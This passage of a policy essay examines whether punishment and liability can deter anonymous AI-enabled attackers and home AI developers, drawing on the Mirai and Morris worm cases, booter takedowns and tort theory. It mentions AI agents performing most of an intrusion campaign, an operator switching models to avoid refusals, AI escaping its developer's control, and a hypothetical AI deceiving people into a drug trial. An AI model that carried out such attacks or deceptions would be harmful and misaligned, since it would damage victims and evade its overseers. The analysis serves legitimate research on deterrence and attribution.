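Nobody seems to have counted how many of the people behind the 289 recorded attacks have faced a court. Police arrested suspects in two of these seven cases, and none of the reports mentions a conviction. Japanese police have also arrested teenagers over break-ins at the phone company Rakuten Mobile and the internet café chain Kaikatsu Club. *AI Hacking Incidents* includes both break-ins but lists the use of AI as only suspected. Seven well-publicised cases can't provide a reliable estimate of p, the probability of punishment in Becker's condition, but they suggest that p depends heavily on where the attacker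 lives. Everyone arrested was within reach of the investigating police, whereas to arrest the suspects in China and North Korea, police would need help from governments that rarely give it.

The arrested suspects in Taiwan and Seoul also wanted money. Someone who sells stolen data needs a buyer, who may talk or attract attention, as Su did. An extortionist has to contact his victims and arrange payment. An attacker who only wants to destroy something has no customers, and a hobbyist who loses control of his AI may never have told anyone about it. So the developers least deterred by the threat of punishment would also skip some of the steps that expose criminals.

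### Clues that AI weakens

Investigators have long relied on hackers reusing their code. Good tools take time to write, so a group uses the same ones for years, and a fragment found in one attack can connect it to another. But an AI agent can write new code for each victim in very little time. Different attackers can also use the same ready-made system. The alleged leader in Seoul used Artex, a Chinese program that tests networks automatically, and so, apparently, did the man who robbed the banks. The two cases occurred in the same country in the same autumn, and investigators could not have told from the tool which of the two they were dealing with.

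Working habits may also become less useful for identifying attackers. People keep office hours, make characteristic typing mistakes and have favourite ways of searching a network. If an agent does 80 to 90% of the work, as in GTG-1002, most of the patterns in the victim's logs come from the model and are shared by everyone else who uses it.

Investigators could also once narrow the list of suspects by how much skill an attack required. A long campaign against many well-defended targets suggested a government, because few others could run one. The Seoul police said that an attack on the scale they uncovered would once have needed a whole organisation. Guru and colleagues found that the median account in their sample used 16 different attack techniques, a range that might have suggested a well-funded group five years earlier. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth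 of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. GTG-1002 used 30, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many.

When AI helps criminal gangs carry out more sophisticated attacks, sophistication becomes weaker evidence that a state was responsible. Suppose the suspects are one state and four gangs, all equally likely at first, and the attack was very sophisticated. If half of the state's attacks are that sophisticated but only one in 200 of each gang's are, the evidence is 100 times as likely if the state did it as if any one gang did (L = 100), and the probability that the state did it is 96%. If AI then brings a quarter of each gang's attacks up to the same standard while the state's attacks stay the same, L falls to 2 and the probability to 33%.

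This argument has limits, because many of the clues in these cases had nothing to do with code or skill. Su's quarrel would have led the police to the same three men even if the men had done everything by hand. Cryptocurrency thieves have to move the money through public ledgers whether a person or an AI planned the break-in. The people who direct the agents still choose the targets, and investigators can infer something about their motives from those choices.

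### Clues that AI adds

Using agents also creates evidence. A hacker working alone doesn't write down what he plans to do and why, but someone directing agents has to explain this in his instructions, often at length and in his own language. The agents then record what they tried. This is why Acronis learned so much from one open server, and why CrowdStrike could find traces of a person in the material from the bank attacks. If police seize a machine used to direct agents, they may find a running record of the operator's plans and the agents' actions.

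The instructions are also samples of the attacker's writing, and AI has become good at working out who wrote an anonymous text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues gave language models pseudonymous online posts. The models extracted details that might identify the writer, such as a job, a city or an unusual interest. They then searched a large set of profiles for similar people and compared the best candidates one by one to reject false matches.

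The researchers tested the method on accounts whose owners they could already identify, so that they could check its answers. In one test, they removed identifying links from the accounts of Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. In another, they split one person's Reddit history into an earlier and a later half and treated the halves as if they belonged to different people. At best, the method found 68% of the true matches while 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. At the same 90% accuracy, the best older method found almost no true matches. An agent with internet access could quickly do work that would take a human investigator hours.

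The anthrax task force spent roughly 580 hours on each person it looked into, which made 10,000 suspects too many to handle. If software could do the first check on each suspect, a small team could look at all of them.

The error rate is still too high for a court. If investigators had writing by 10,000 anonymous developers, all of whom had profiles under their real names, then at the best rates in the paper they would correctly name 6,800 of them and wrongly name about 760 other people. Each wrongly named person would resemble the developer in job, town and interests, much as Steven Hatfill resembled the anthrax attacker. Police could therefore use the method to find people to investigate, but they would need separate evidence to prove a case, for instance from a search of the suspect's computer.

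The people in the experiments had also written a good deal in public, and they were not criminals trying to hide. If an attacker has never posted anything, there is no public writing to compare. The method also needs a text from the attacker to start with. Investigators had the operator's notes in the July attack, but if an agent needs only one short instruction and nobody finds the machine it ran on, there may be no text at all.

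Which side benefits more probably depends on how much of the work people still do, and in 2026 they did a lot of it. The BOSSAI operator accumulated tens of thousands of files partly because his models were poor and he had to coordinate agents that misunderstood him. A developer with general AI could give it a goal and leave it alone, and so might leave fewer records.

### When the attacker has trained the model

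If the attacker has trained his own model and runs it himself, there is no customer account and no provider to notice repeated attacks. The model will refuse requests only if he has trained it to, so he doesn't have to use a worse model to avoid refusals, as the BOSSAI operator did. Investigators would have the traces on the victims' systems and ordinary leads such as payments. With luck, they might also recover a copy of the model or some of its output.

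Researchers have begun to develop ways of tracing such material to its source, which is easiest for text from a well-known model. Sun and colleagues, in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), trained a classifier on the answers of five chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. It identified which of them had written a new answer 97% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The chatbots differed partly in word choice, and the differences survived when another model rephrased or translated the text. But the classifier only had to choose among five models, and it had been trained on all of them. The problem is much harder in practice, as when Dream failed to identify the model used in the Taiwan attack.

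A second line of work tests whether one model was derived from another, since many models are modified copies. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to do this without seeing the models' parameters. The researchers gave two models the same prompts and counted how often both produced the same next word. Unrelated models sometimes agree because they have learned the same language, so the researchers measured that background rate with a set of other models. If a pair agreed significantly more often, they concluded that one derived from the other. On collections of more than 600 public models, 90 to 95% of the relationships they reported were real, and they found 80 to 90% of those that existed.

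Investigators who have a model's parameters can learn more about its origin, because a trained model keeps some trace of the random numbers it started from. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu and colleagues used this trace to test whether two models had started from the same random numbers. They compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair that shared an origin, even when one of the two had been trained much further.

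In a case like BOSSAI, such tests might show which open-weight model the attacker had modified. That would be of limited use, because thousands of other people may have downloaded the same model. The tests would help more if the attacker had modified a stolen model that only a few employees could have copied.

If someone had trained a model from scratch, the tests would correctly show no known relatives. Investigators could then infer that they were looking for a developer rather than someone who had downloaded a model, but this would narrow the search substantially only if few people, rather than thousands, could train such a system. To identify the developer, they would still need a suspect whose computer they could search for a match.

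The model itself might contain clues to who developed it. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2021) showed that GPT-2, an early language model, had memorised hundreds of passages from its training text, some of which included people's names, telephone numbers and email addresses. A home developer might well train a model partly on his own files, and investigators with a copy of the model could search it for text from those files. Nobody appears to have tried this in a criminal case.

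All of these methods also assume that the AI is a language model of a familiar design. Byrnes expects general AI to come from a different learning algorithm, perhaps one that keeps learning while it runs. Two copies of such a system would diverge as they learned, and investigators would need new tests to tell whether they had started out identical.

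## The Mirai botnet: whether arrests and sentences deter anonymous programmers

Tracing an attacker allows a court to punish him, but the punishment deters others only if they expect to be caught too. Programmers who attack other people's computers have faced the threat of punishment for years. In one well-documented case, three young Americans wrote a program called Mirai, published it and later confessed, while other people kept using it.

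### Three young men and 300,000 devices

A botnet is a group of computers that someone has infected and controls without the owners' knowledge. Paras Jha wrote code for the Mirai botnet in about July 2016 and ran it with Josiah White and Dalton Norman. According to the Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* (2017) with Jha, they took over more than 300,000 devices. Most were household equipment such as cameras, routers and digital video recorders. On command, the devices carried out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, sending traffic to the same target at once to overwhelm its internet connection.

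The three men attacked business competitors and people they held grudges against. They also rented the botnet to other criminals and demanded money from companies in exchange for not attacking them. Jha and White had founded a company that sold protection against such attacks, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2017), the website of security journalist Brian Krebs. In September 2016 a Mirai attack, reportedly the largest DDoS attack recorded at the time, took Krebs's site offline for nearly four days.

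Jha posted Mirai's source code on HackForums, a large hacking forum, on 30 September 2016. The date comes from *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019), a study of police action against DDoS attacks. Jha used the pseudonym Anna Senpai, and later admitted that he wanted "plausible deniability" if the police found the code on his computers. Three weeks after the post, someone used Mirai to attack Dyn, an internet infrastructure company, and many people lost access to Twitter, PayPal, Reddit and Netflix. Courthouse News reported that prosecutors did not believe Jha and his partners had carried out this attack, since the code was already public.

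Krebs named Jha and White as Mirai's likely authors in January 2017. Prosecutors did not explain in the plea agreements how the FBI had found them, but the group had left investigators many leads. They had advertised for customers, negotiated with them, feuded with the owners of rival botnets and demanded payment from victims. Jha also kept some of the equipment at his family's home. British and French agencies helped the FBI, as did companies including Google, Cloudflare and Coinbase, according to the Justice Department.

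All three pleaded guilty in December 2017 in Alaska, where some of the infected devices were. The charge carried up to five years in prison. In September 2018 a judge sentenced each of them to five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service, and ordered each to pay $127,000 in restitution. The court cited their "extraordinary cooperation", according to KrebsOnSecurity (2018). They had helped the FBI with other complex investigations, and the Justice Department's *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance* says their sentences required them to keep helping.

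A judge in New Jersey sentenced Jha again that October, for attacks on Rutgers University between November 2014 and September 2016. The judge gave him six months of home confinement and ordered him to pay $8.6 million, more than the 22-year-old was likely ever to earn.

### How fear of arrest made things worse

Jha evidently thought the police might catch him. In Becker's terms, his estimate of the probability of punishment (p) had risen, but he responded by protecting himself and then went back to crime. By December 2016 he was building another botnet with Norman, this time for advertising fraud. It grew to more than 100,000 devices and earned the group about 100 bitcoin, then worth over $180,000, according to a second *Plea Agreement* (2017). The botnet was still running when Krebs published Jha's name.

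Publishing Mirai's code made possession of it much weaker evidence of guilt. Suppose police have 1,000 equally likely suspects, one of whom is the culprit and certainly has a copy, and they find the code on one suspect's computer. If only one innocent suspect in 10,000 would have a copy, the probability that this suspect is guilty is 91%. If the code is public and one innocent suspect in 20 has downloaded it out of curiosity, the probability is 2%. Publishing the code did not protect Jha, presumably because the FBI had other evidence against him.

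Publishing the code also allowed many more people to launch such attacks. At first, a Mirai attack could have come only from the three authors or their paying customers, but afterwards it could have come from anyone who had copied the code. In August 2018, American prosecutors charged a 20-year-old from Washington State with operating Satori, a descendant of Mirai that had infected hundreds of thousands of wireless routers, KrebsOnSecurity reported. Convicting the original authors had not helped solve that case, so investigators had to start again with a new suspect.

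Fear of punishment therefore contributed to the most lasting harm in the case. Jha had already committed a serious crime, and publishing the code seemed to reduce his risk without adding much to his sentence. Prosecutors listed the publication among his attempts to conceal evidence, but charged him with conspiracy to damage computers. Economists recommend marginal deterrence, in which the penalty rises with each further harm so that someone who has already broken the law still has a reason to stop. A person who had illegally trained a dangerous AI would need to know that releasing it would bring a far harsher penalty than surrendering it, because if both carried a life sentence, the law would give him no reason to surrender it.

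### Publishing a model's weights

A developer who published the weights of a dangerous model would be doing much the same as Jha. The police could arrest him and delete his files, but they could not recall the copies that strangers had downloaded. After publication, the threat of punishment has to deter everyone with a copy, not just the developer, and any of them might be responsible for the next attack.

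The comparison understates the danger in one respect. Mirai broke into devices through particular weaknesses, including unchanged default passwords, and each repair left it with fewer targets. General AI could search for new weaknesses, so no fixed list of repairs would stop it. Defenders could download the same model to find weaknesses first, but many owners of household devices never install repairs.

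The size of large AI models offers some protection against their spread today. Jha could post Mirai's code on a forum, whereas a model like Kimi K3 fills terabytes and few people can run it. But if Byrnes is right that general AI will run on a gaming card, its weights would have to be small enough to share easily. Someone could also describe the training method in a few pages, and readers could then train their own models without exchanging weights.

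### The chance of being caught and the length of the sentence

Whether the Mirai sentences could have deterred anyone depends on what offenders respond to. Nagin's (2013) review, *Deterrence*, reported that studies of changes in police presence consistently found that police presence deters crime. Lengthening already long prison sentences had at most a modest deterrent effect.

Nagin refined this conclusion in a later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, which finds that the certainty of being caught by the police deters people, rather than the severity of the punishment. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's work by the US National Institute of Justice, adds that even draconian punishment is ineffective if criminals see only a slim chance of getting caught. Tyler's 2024 review for the research company NSI ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and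 its severity last. Mirai's creators received their sentences two years after the attacks.

This evidence goes against the simple version of Becker's condition (p × F > b), in which doubling the penalty makes up for halving the chance of punishment. One likely reason is that offenders care less about the distant future, so a tenth year in prison deters them less than the first. People may also treat a small risk as no risk. In either case, threatening longer sentences would do little to deter secret AI developers if the authorities could not find them.

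The finding has limits because most of the research concerns ordinary crime, and comparisons of long sentences with longer ones are weak evidence about offences that carry no real penalty. Police presence also deters crime partly because people can see it. A burglar can see a patrol car outside the house, but a programmer at home has to judge his risk from news of arrests and what other people tell him.

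Leniency can be worthwhile if the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. The court kept the Mirai authors out of prison, which reduced the penalty that future offenders could expect. In exchange, the FBI got help identifying other suspects, making those suspects more likely to be punished.

### Police action against attack-for-hire services

Researchers have measured the effect of arrests on one group of cybercriminals, the people who run and use "booters". These are websites that carry out DDoS attacks for customers, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Many customers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Booter operators interviewed in 2014 were not worried about the police.

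Collier and colleagues combined data from a network of decoy computers, which had recorded certain common kinds of DDoS attack since 2014, with the running totals of attacks that booters display on their websites to attract customers. They used the decoy data to estimate how many attacks to expect each week between June 2016 and April 2019, given the upward trend and seasonal changes such as school holidays. They then looked for periods in which the real number fell well below the estimate, and checked what the police and courts were doing at the time.

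Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, used similar statistics to study a larger international campaign. In December 2022 the FBI took over 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of the services then running. American prosecutors charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. A second wave in May 2023 hit 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. The researchers compared four independent sets of attack records. They also hosted the police notice that replaced each seized site, so they could count visits.

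| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentence in the case of the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Second Mirai sentence and other events, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |
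| First international wave, December 2022 | −20% to −40% | At most 6 weeks |
| Second international wave, May 2023 | No clear change | None |

Sentences had no consistent effect on attacks. The largest drop followed Jha's second sentence, which involved no prison. Attacks did not fall significantly after a British court gave the 19-year-old operator of Titaniumstresser two years in custody in April 2017. This contrast fits Nagin's finding about severity, although other events in October 2018 may explain part of the drop after Jha's sentence. Attacks on targets in France and Russia did not fall significantly after that sentence, perhaps because people there paid less attention to an American trial.

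The method also makes it easy to see a connection where none exists. Collier and colleagues first found the drops and then matched them with events, choosing from about a dozen arrests, sentences and takedowns in less than three years, so they are cautious about cause and effect. Their best evidence is that the drops often differed between countries in ways that made sense.

Takedowns had clearer but temporary effects. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined the FBI's December 2018 operation using traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. It too found only a temporary reduction, and one booter quickly returned at a new address. After the first wave in 2022, 25 of the 48 booters came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 came back after the second wave. Attacks usually decline around Christmas, so Vu and colleagues regard their estimate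 for the first wave as an upper limit.

Still, some operators gave up. Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 23 never returned, and one operator told customers that the income was too risky now that more police action was coming. The services that returned received 80 to 90% fewer visits than before. On HackForums, where people had once mocked the ability of the British police, users now spoke of arrest as a real possibility. Repeated police action can therefore make punishment seem more likely, even if the number of attacks recovers. However, one operator who quit put his source code up for sale, so a new owner could keep using it.

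The cheapest measure may have worked best. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for Google advertisements that told people searching for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal. Only users in Britain saw them. Collier and colleagues indexed British and American attacks to a starting value of 100. During 2017, the slope of the trend was 3.2 in Britain and 5.3 in America. While the advertisements ran, the British slope fell to about zero and the American one rose to 6.8. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues. Growth resumed a few months after it ended, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

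Collier and colleagues doubt that the advertisements made people recalculate their risks. They think that many newcomers believed booters were harmless and more or less legal, and that the advertisements corrected this. A similar warning might stop a hobbyist who did not know that a certain kind of AI training was illegal, but a determined attacker would learn nothing new from it.

### Someone who needs to act only once

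The people in these studies differ from the most dangerous AI developers in ways that make them easier to deter. They wanted money, status or revenge on another player. Most were young and had careers to lose. They were also careless. Fewer than 3% of visits to the seized sites came through public services that hide a user's address. If police action reduces attacks by people like these for only six weeks, it will probably do less against someone more committed and more careful.

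Repetition matters even more. Suppose each attack carries a 2% chance of losing 1,000 to punishment, an expected loss of 20. Someone who gains 1 from each attack should never start, and if he carried out 50 attacks, the police would have about a 64% chance of catching him. An attacker who gains the same total of 50 from a single attack has an expected loss of only 20, so the threat does not deter him.

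In reality, the chance of punishment would not be the same for both. Police ignore most small DDoS attacks, but they would investigate a catastrophe for years, as the FBI did after the anthrax letters. Someone who attacks only once could still avoid most of the mistakes that expose repeat offenders, and investigators would have no earlier attack to compare it with.

Police also lose the chance to intervene early when a developer has no earlier offences. Jha had been attacking Rutgers for well over a year before he wrote Mirai, so an arrest in 2015 might have prevented it. After a leak revealed the customers of a booter called LizardStresser, British police visited about 50 people who had registered there and warned them about the law. The best opportunity to stop a developer with no such history would be while he is training the model, but someone would have to notice the training.

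Takedowns depend on the offender having a public business. A booter has to tell its customers where to find it, so the police can find it too, and even a short closure costs it money. A secret AI developer has no website to close, and delaying the work by six weeks would achieve little.

Deterring AI developers could have a more lasting effect in one way. When a booter closes, its customers still want to attack people and can switch to another service, which is probably one reason the number of attacks recovers. A developer who abandons a planned attack leaves no customers for someone else to serve. But suppose the world could otherwise expect ten independent attacks, and the threat made half of all would-be attackers give up, about the same proportion as the booters that never returned. The world could still expect five attacks, and the chance of at least one would be above 99%.

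### Accountability across borders

Some researchers argue that because past efforts were weak, governments should punish more consistently. Siebens and Pytlak (2025), in *Beyond Denial*, a report from the Stimson Center, an American research institute, argue that better defences alone have not reduced cyberattacks enough. They want governments to state clearly what they will punish, whether the offender is a state, a company or an individual, and to follow through with indictments and sanctions. They also propose shared standards of evidence for attribution. If several countries accepted the same evidence, an offender could not rely on one of them to dismiss it.

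There is a good case that arrests deter individuals. Booter operators felt safe in 2014 partly because the police had mostly left them alone, and attitudes changed once arrests became regular. An indictment can also restrict a suspect whom the police cannot reach, since he risks arrest whenever he travels. But prosecutors cannot indict someone nobody has identified, however strong the political resolve. Siebens and Pytlak consider cyber deterrence mainly a question of such resolve, and that may be true for hostile governments, whose identity is often known.

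It is also hard to show that such penalties work. Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, point out that researchers struggle to tell whether a deterrent measure caused a particular outcome. They write mainly about states, which can hide behind proxies such as criminal groups. They still think it would be a mistake to dismiss deterrence altogether, partly because attribution has become faster and more precise.

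Authorities may be unable to arrest or prosecute a suspect even after identifying them. Mirai's creators all lived in the United States, so the case required no extradition. The Webstresser arrests required cooperation between Britain, Croatia, Canada and Serbia. Israeli police arrested two men over vDOS within hours of an article by Krebs in September 2016, but their case was apparently still unresolved three years later. The Webstresser takedown had no significant effect on attacks against Russian targets, a result that Collier and colleagues connect with Russia's approach to extradition.

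Offenders can also move their business to places where the police have less power. American companies had registered 88% of the web addresses the FBI seized in the first international wave, but only 69% of those in the second. The second wave involved just 13 addresses, so the difference may be due to chance, though moving is an obvious response.

AI developers could also be harder to extradite, because extradition usually requires that the act be a crime in both countries. Nearly every country punishes computer intrusion, but only a few might outlaw training certain AI models. Suppose 5% of 10,000 secret developers lived in countries that refused to act. Those 500 people would have almost nothing to fear from a court, however well the other countries cooperated. If any of them published a model, people everywhere could use it.

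Governments might cooperate more over dangerous AI than they have over cybercrime. A state can tolerate hackers who attack only foreigners, but an AI that escaped its developer's control might kill people at home, as a terrorist's biological weapon might. But the authorities would have to believe in that danger before an attack happened.

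## The Morris worm: the developer who intends no harm

The creators of Mirai wanted to knock their victims offline, but Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, disabled computers across the United States by accident in November 1988. The press named him within days and a court later punished him, so the threat of punishment was real. It did not deter him, probably because he did not expect to do any damage.

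### A program that copied itself too often

Morris wrote a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another by itself. According to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that ruled on his case in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how weak computer network security was. He designed the worm to spread widely, use very little computing time and escape notice.

Several copies on one machine would slow it down and reveal the worm, so the worm first checked whether a machine already had a copy. Morris worried that programmers would protect their machines by faking a "yes", so he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer. He expected copies to disappear whenever someone shut a computer down, typically every week or two. A machine checked once a day would have gained only one or two extra copies between shutdowns, but one checked 100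 times an hour would have gained about 14 every hour. Morris had badly underestimated the number of checks, and many machines filled up with copies until they crashed. A trial on a few computers might not have revealed the mistake, because the number of copies checking any one machine rose with the size of the network.

Morris released the worm on 2 November from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide that it came from Cornell. When he saw how fast it was spreading, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they eventually sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. *With Microscope and Tweezers*, the MIT team's account, describes how programmers there and elsewhere had to take the worm apart themselves.

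The worm infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, according to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office. People at MIT had estimated that the worm reached about a tenth of their machines, and others extrapolated the figure by applying that share to the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. But other sites may not have had as high a share of vulnerable machines as MIT. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users over the network estimated that the worm had infected 1,000 to 3,000 computers.

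Estimates of the cost differed even more. Virus Bulletin's *Morris Sentenced* reports that an industry association put the damage at $96 million, which a Cornell inquiry dismissed as grossly exaggerated. Most knowledgeable observers accepted $200,000.

Morris's precautions did not keep him anonymous for long. A friend telephoned The New York Times to say that the worm was a harmless experiment gone wrong, and accidentally revealed Morris's initials. Ten days after the release, The Harvard Crimson (1988) explained how Morris's program worked.

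In early 1990 Morris became the first person a jury convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The judge gave him three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Spafford (1994), a computer scientist who had analysed the worm, wrote that the sentence was outside the federal sentencing guidelines.

Morris argued on appeal that he had never intended to stop anyone from using a computer. The law punished people who intentionally accessed certain computers without permission and thereby caused a loss of at least $1,000. The appeal court held that "intentionally" applied only to the access, so prosecutors did not have to prove that Morris meant to do harm. An earlier version of the law had also required a guilty state of mind for the damage, but Congress dropped that requirement in 1986.

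### Two estimates of the same risk

The ruling made it easier to convict people like Morris but could do little to deter them. The offence required a loss, so someone sure his worm would cause none had little reason to think the penalty applied to him.

For an accident, Becker's condition needs another term. Let q be the developer's own estimate of the chance that his project will do harm, and p the chance that he is punished if it does. The threat works when

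p × q × F > b

Suppose a hobbyist values training a general AI at $2,000 and regards the punishment for a serious accident as equivalent to losing $1 million. He is certain that the police would catch him. The true chance of an accident is 1 in 100. If he knew this, he would expect to lose $10,000 and would abandon the project. But he believes the chance is 1 in 100,000, so he expects to lose $10 and goes ahead. To deter him without correcting his estimate, the state would have to threaten a penalty he regarded as equivalent to losing $200 million, which is more than any court can take from an ordinary person.

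If 10,000 developers make the same mistake, they will expect 0.1 accidents between them, and there will be about 100.

The threat still helps if some of them judge the risk correctly. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 know the true risk and give up. The remaining 1,000 will cause about ten accidents, instead of the 100 that all 10,000 would have caused. But those who go ahead underestimate the danger most and are the least likely to take precautions, so a harsher penalty would mainly discourage people who were already cautious.

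Correcting the hobbyist's estimate of the risk may be easier than raising the penalty. Persuading him that the risk is 1 in 1,000 would raise his expected loss as much as making the penalty 100 times heavier. The British advertisements about booters seem to have worked by correcting a false belief, although that belief was about the law. But experts disagree about the danger of general AI, so a hobbyist could easily find someone reputable who shared his optimism.

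Misjudged risk may not be the only reason the threat of punishment failed to deter Morris. He tried to hide where the worm came from, so he evidently thought that someone might object, and he may also have expected to stay anonymous. Nobody knows how likely he thought either outcome was. Still, he tried to send out instructions for killing the worm, which is hard to explain if he wanted the damage or was indifferent to it.

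Fear of punishment can also make an accident worse. Someone who has lost control of an AI may know best how to stop it, and his knowledge is more useful the sooner he shares it. If speaking up means prison, he has a reason to wait or to warn people anonymously, and they may not trust an anonymous warning. A lighter penalty for those who report an accident at once would reduce this problem, but it would also weaken the threat of punishment a little.

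### More harm than the culprit can pay for

Most unintended harm is a matter for tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. The prospect of paying should make people careful, but any liability beyond a person's assets has no effect on him. Someone who cannot pay for the harm he causes is called judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000.

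The gap is much larger for a home developer. Suppose he has $100,000 to lose and his AI could do $1 billion of damage.

| | True risk, 1 in 100 | His estimate, 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to other people | $10 million | $10,000 |
| Expected payment by the developer | $1,000 | $1 |

Even if he knew the true risk, he would go ahead, because an expected payment of $1,000 is less than the $2,000 the project is worth to him. So better information would not be enough to deter him if a lawsuit were all he had to fear. Because he also underestimates the risk, he expects to pay only $1 for a project that costs other people $10 million on average.

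Lack of assets also discourages precautions. In Shavell's model, a person decides how much to spend on care, x, when the probability of an accident, a(x), falls as he spends more. The best choice for society minimises x + a(x) × H, where H is the harm. If he has to pay for any accident he causes, he will instead minimise x + a(x) × y, where y is his assets. When y is low enough, he will spend nothing.

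The result depends on the kind of liability. Under strict liability, a person pays for the harm he causes however careful he was, while under negligence he pays only if he failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the hobbyist could halve the risk, from 1% to 0.5%, by spending $800 on safety, and a court would regard this as reasonable care. This would reduce the expected harm to other people by $5 million. Under strict liability he would have no reason to spend the money, since his expected payment would fall by only $500. Under negligence he would escape liability and save $1,000 in expected payments, which is more than the $800 cost.

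Ramakrishnan uses this argument in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* to defend negligence liability for AI companies. Under strict liability, a company worth less than $1 trillion loses no more by causing $5 trillion of damage than by causing $1 trillion. Under negligence, it can at least avoid liability by being careful. The argument is weaker for a lone hobbyist, because the only reasonable precaution might be not to train the system, and because he is unlikely to know what a court would expect of him.

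Ramakrishnan also points out that the prospect of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating the risks of their own systems, since the results could become evidence against them. A hobbyist who believes his project is safe may therefore have a reason not to check.

### Safety rules or lawsuits

The main alternative is to tell people beforehand what they may do. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which appeared in a journal in 1984, identified four considerations that decide between the two:

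- **Knowledge of the risk.** Liability leaves the decision to the person who runs the activity, which is sensible if he understands its dangers better than the authorities do.
- **Ability to pay.** Rules are preferable if the harm could exceed the culprit's assets.
- **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** Rules are also preferable if victims often cannot identify who harmed them, or cannot prove it.
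- **Administrative cost.** Courts need to act only after harm has occurred, whereas regulators have to check people who would never have caused any.

The second and third points clearly support rules for a secret AI developer. The first is less certain, because he knows his own program better than any official, but an official who has seen many such systems may have a better idea of how often they go wrong.

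The fourth consideration, administrative cost, strongly favours liability. Shavell (2012) later showed in a simple model that the negligence rule has an inherent cost advantage over regulation because courts examine behaviour only when harm has occurred. In the example of 10,000 hobbyists, courts would handle about 100 accidents, while regulators would have to find all 10,000 developers among perhaps 100 million people with suitable graphics cards. Anonymity therefore makes rules expensive to enforce, as well as making lawsuits ineffective.

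Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both liability and regulation is generally best, since regulators lack knowledge and liability fails when people escape suit or cannot pay. For a catastrophic accident at home, though, liability adds so little that prevention would depend almost entirely on regulation.

### Paying for near misses

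Several legal scholars think liability can do more in the case of AI than this suggests. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes that when an AI system causes modest harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages (damages beyond compensation) for the risk the developer took.

In his example, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a dangerous drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each victim would receive an extra $20 million. The company would then have to take the risk of catastrophe seriously, even though nobody could collect $1 trillion from it afterwards.

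The method requires courts to estimate the chance of something that did not occur, which would have been hard in the case of the Morris worm. GAO found that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage, but Morris had not made them, and a jury would have had to guess how likely he was to make a worse mistake. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that such awards would send developers a very noisy signal. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate the risk, and must do so before a failure has revealed anything about the system.

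The scheme also needs enough near misses. Weil calculates in the Noema magazine essay *Your AI Breaks It?* that 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe would let punitive damages cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten near misses, they would cover up to ten times that loss, which is too little for the worst risks.

A hobbyist would run out of money long before that. If 1,000 near misses each cost a different developer his entire $100,000, the total collected would be $100 million, a tenth of the damage from one $1 billion catastrophe.

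Compulsory insurance deals more directly with misjudged risk. Weil would require developers to carry cover that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models, so that a more cautious insurer also judges the risk. The hobbyist may believe that the chance of an accident is 1 in 100,000, but an insurer that puts it at 1 in 100 would charge at least $10 million to cover $1 billion of damage. He could not pay that, so he could not lawfully train the system. Insurers may refuse to sell this cover at any price. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

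### A developer nobody knows of

These proposals are mainly about companies with names, addresses and money. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, would give victims of frontier AI six years to sue after discovering an injury, but the extra time helps only if they can find out whom to sue.

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish culprits who cannot pay from those who are never found. Larger damages can make up for a low chance of being found, as Becker's harsher penalties do, but only if the culprit can afford them. A secret developer with $100,000 is both hard to find and unable to pay, so larger awards would not help.

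An insurance requirement would not deter him either. He would train without a policy, as some people drive without one. The requirement would then amount to a ban on uninsured training, and to enforce it the authorities would have to find out that he was breaking it.

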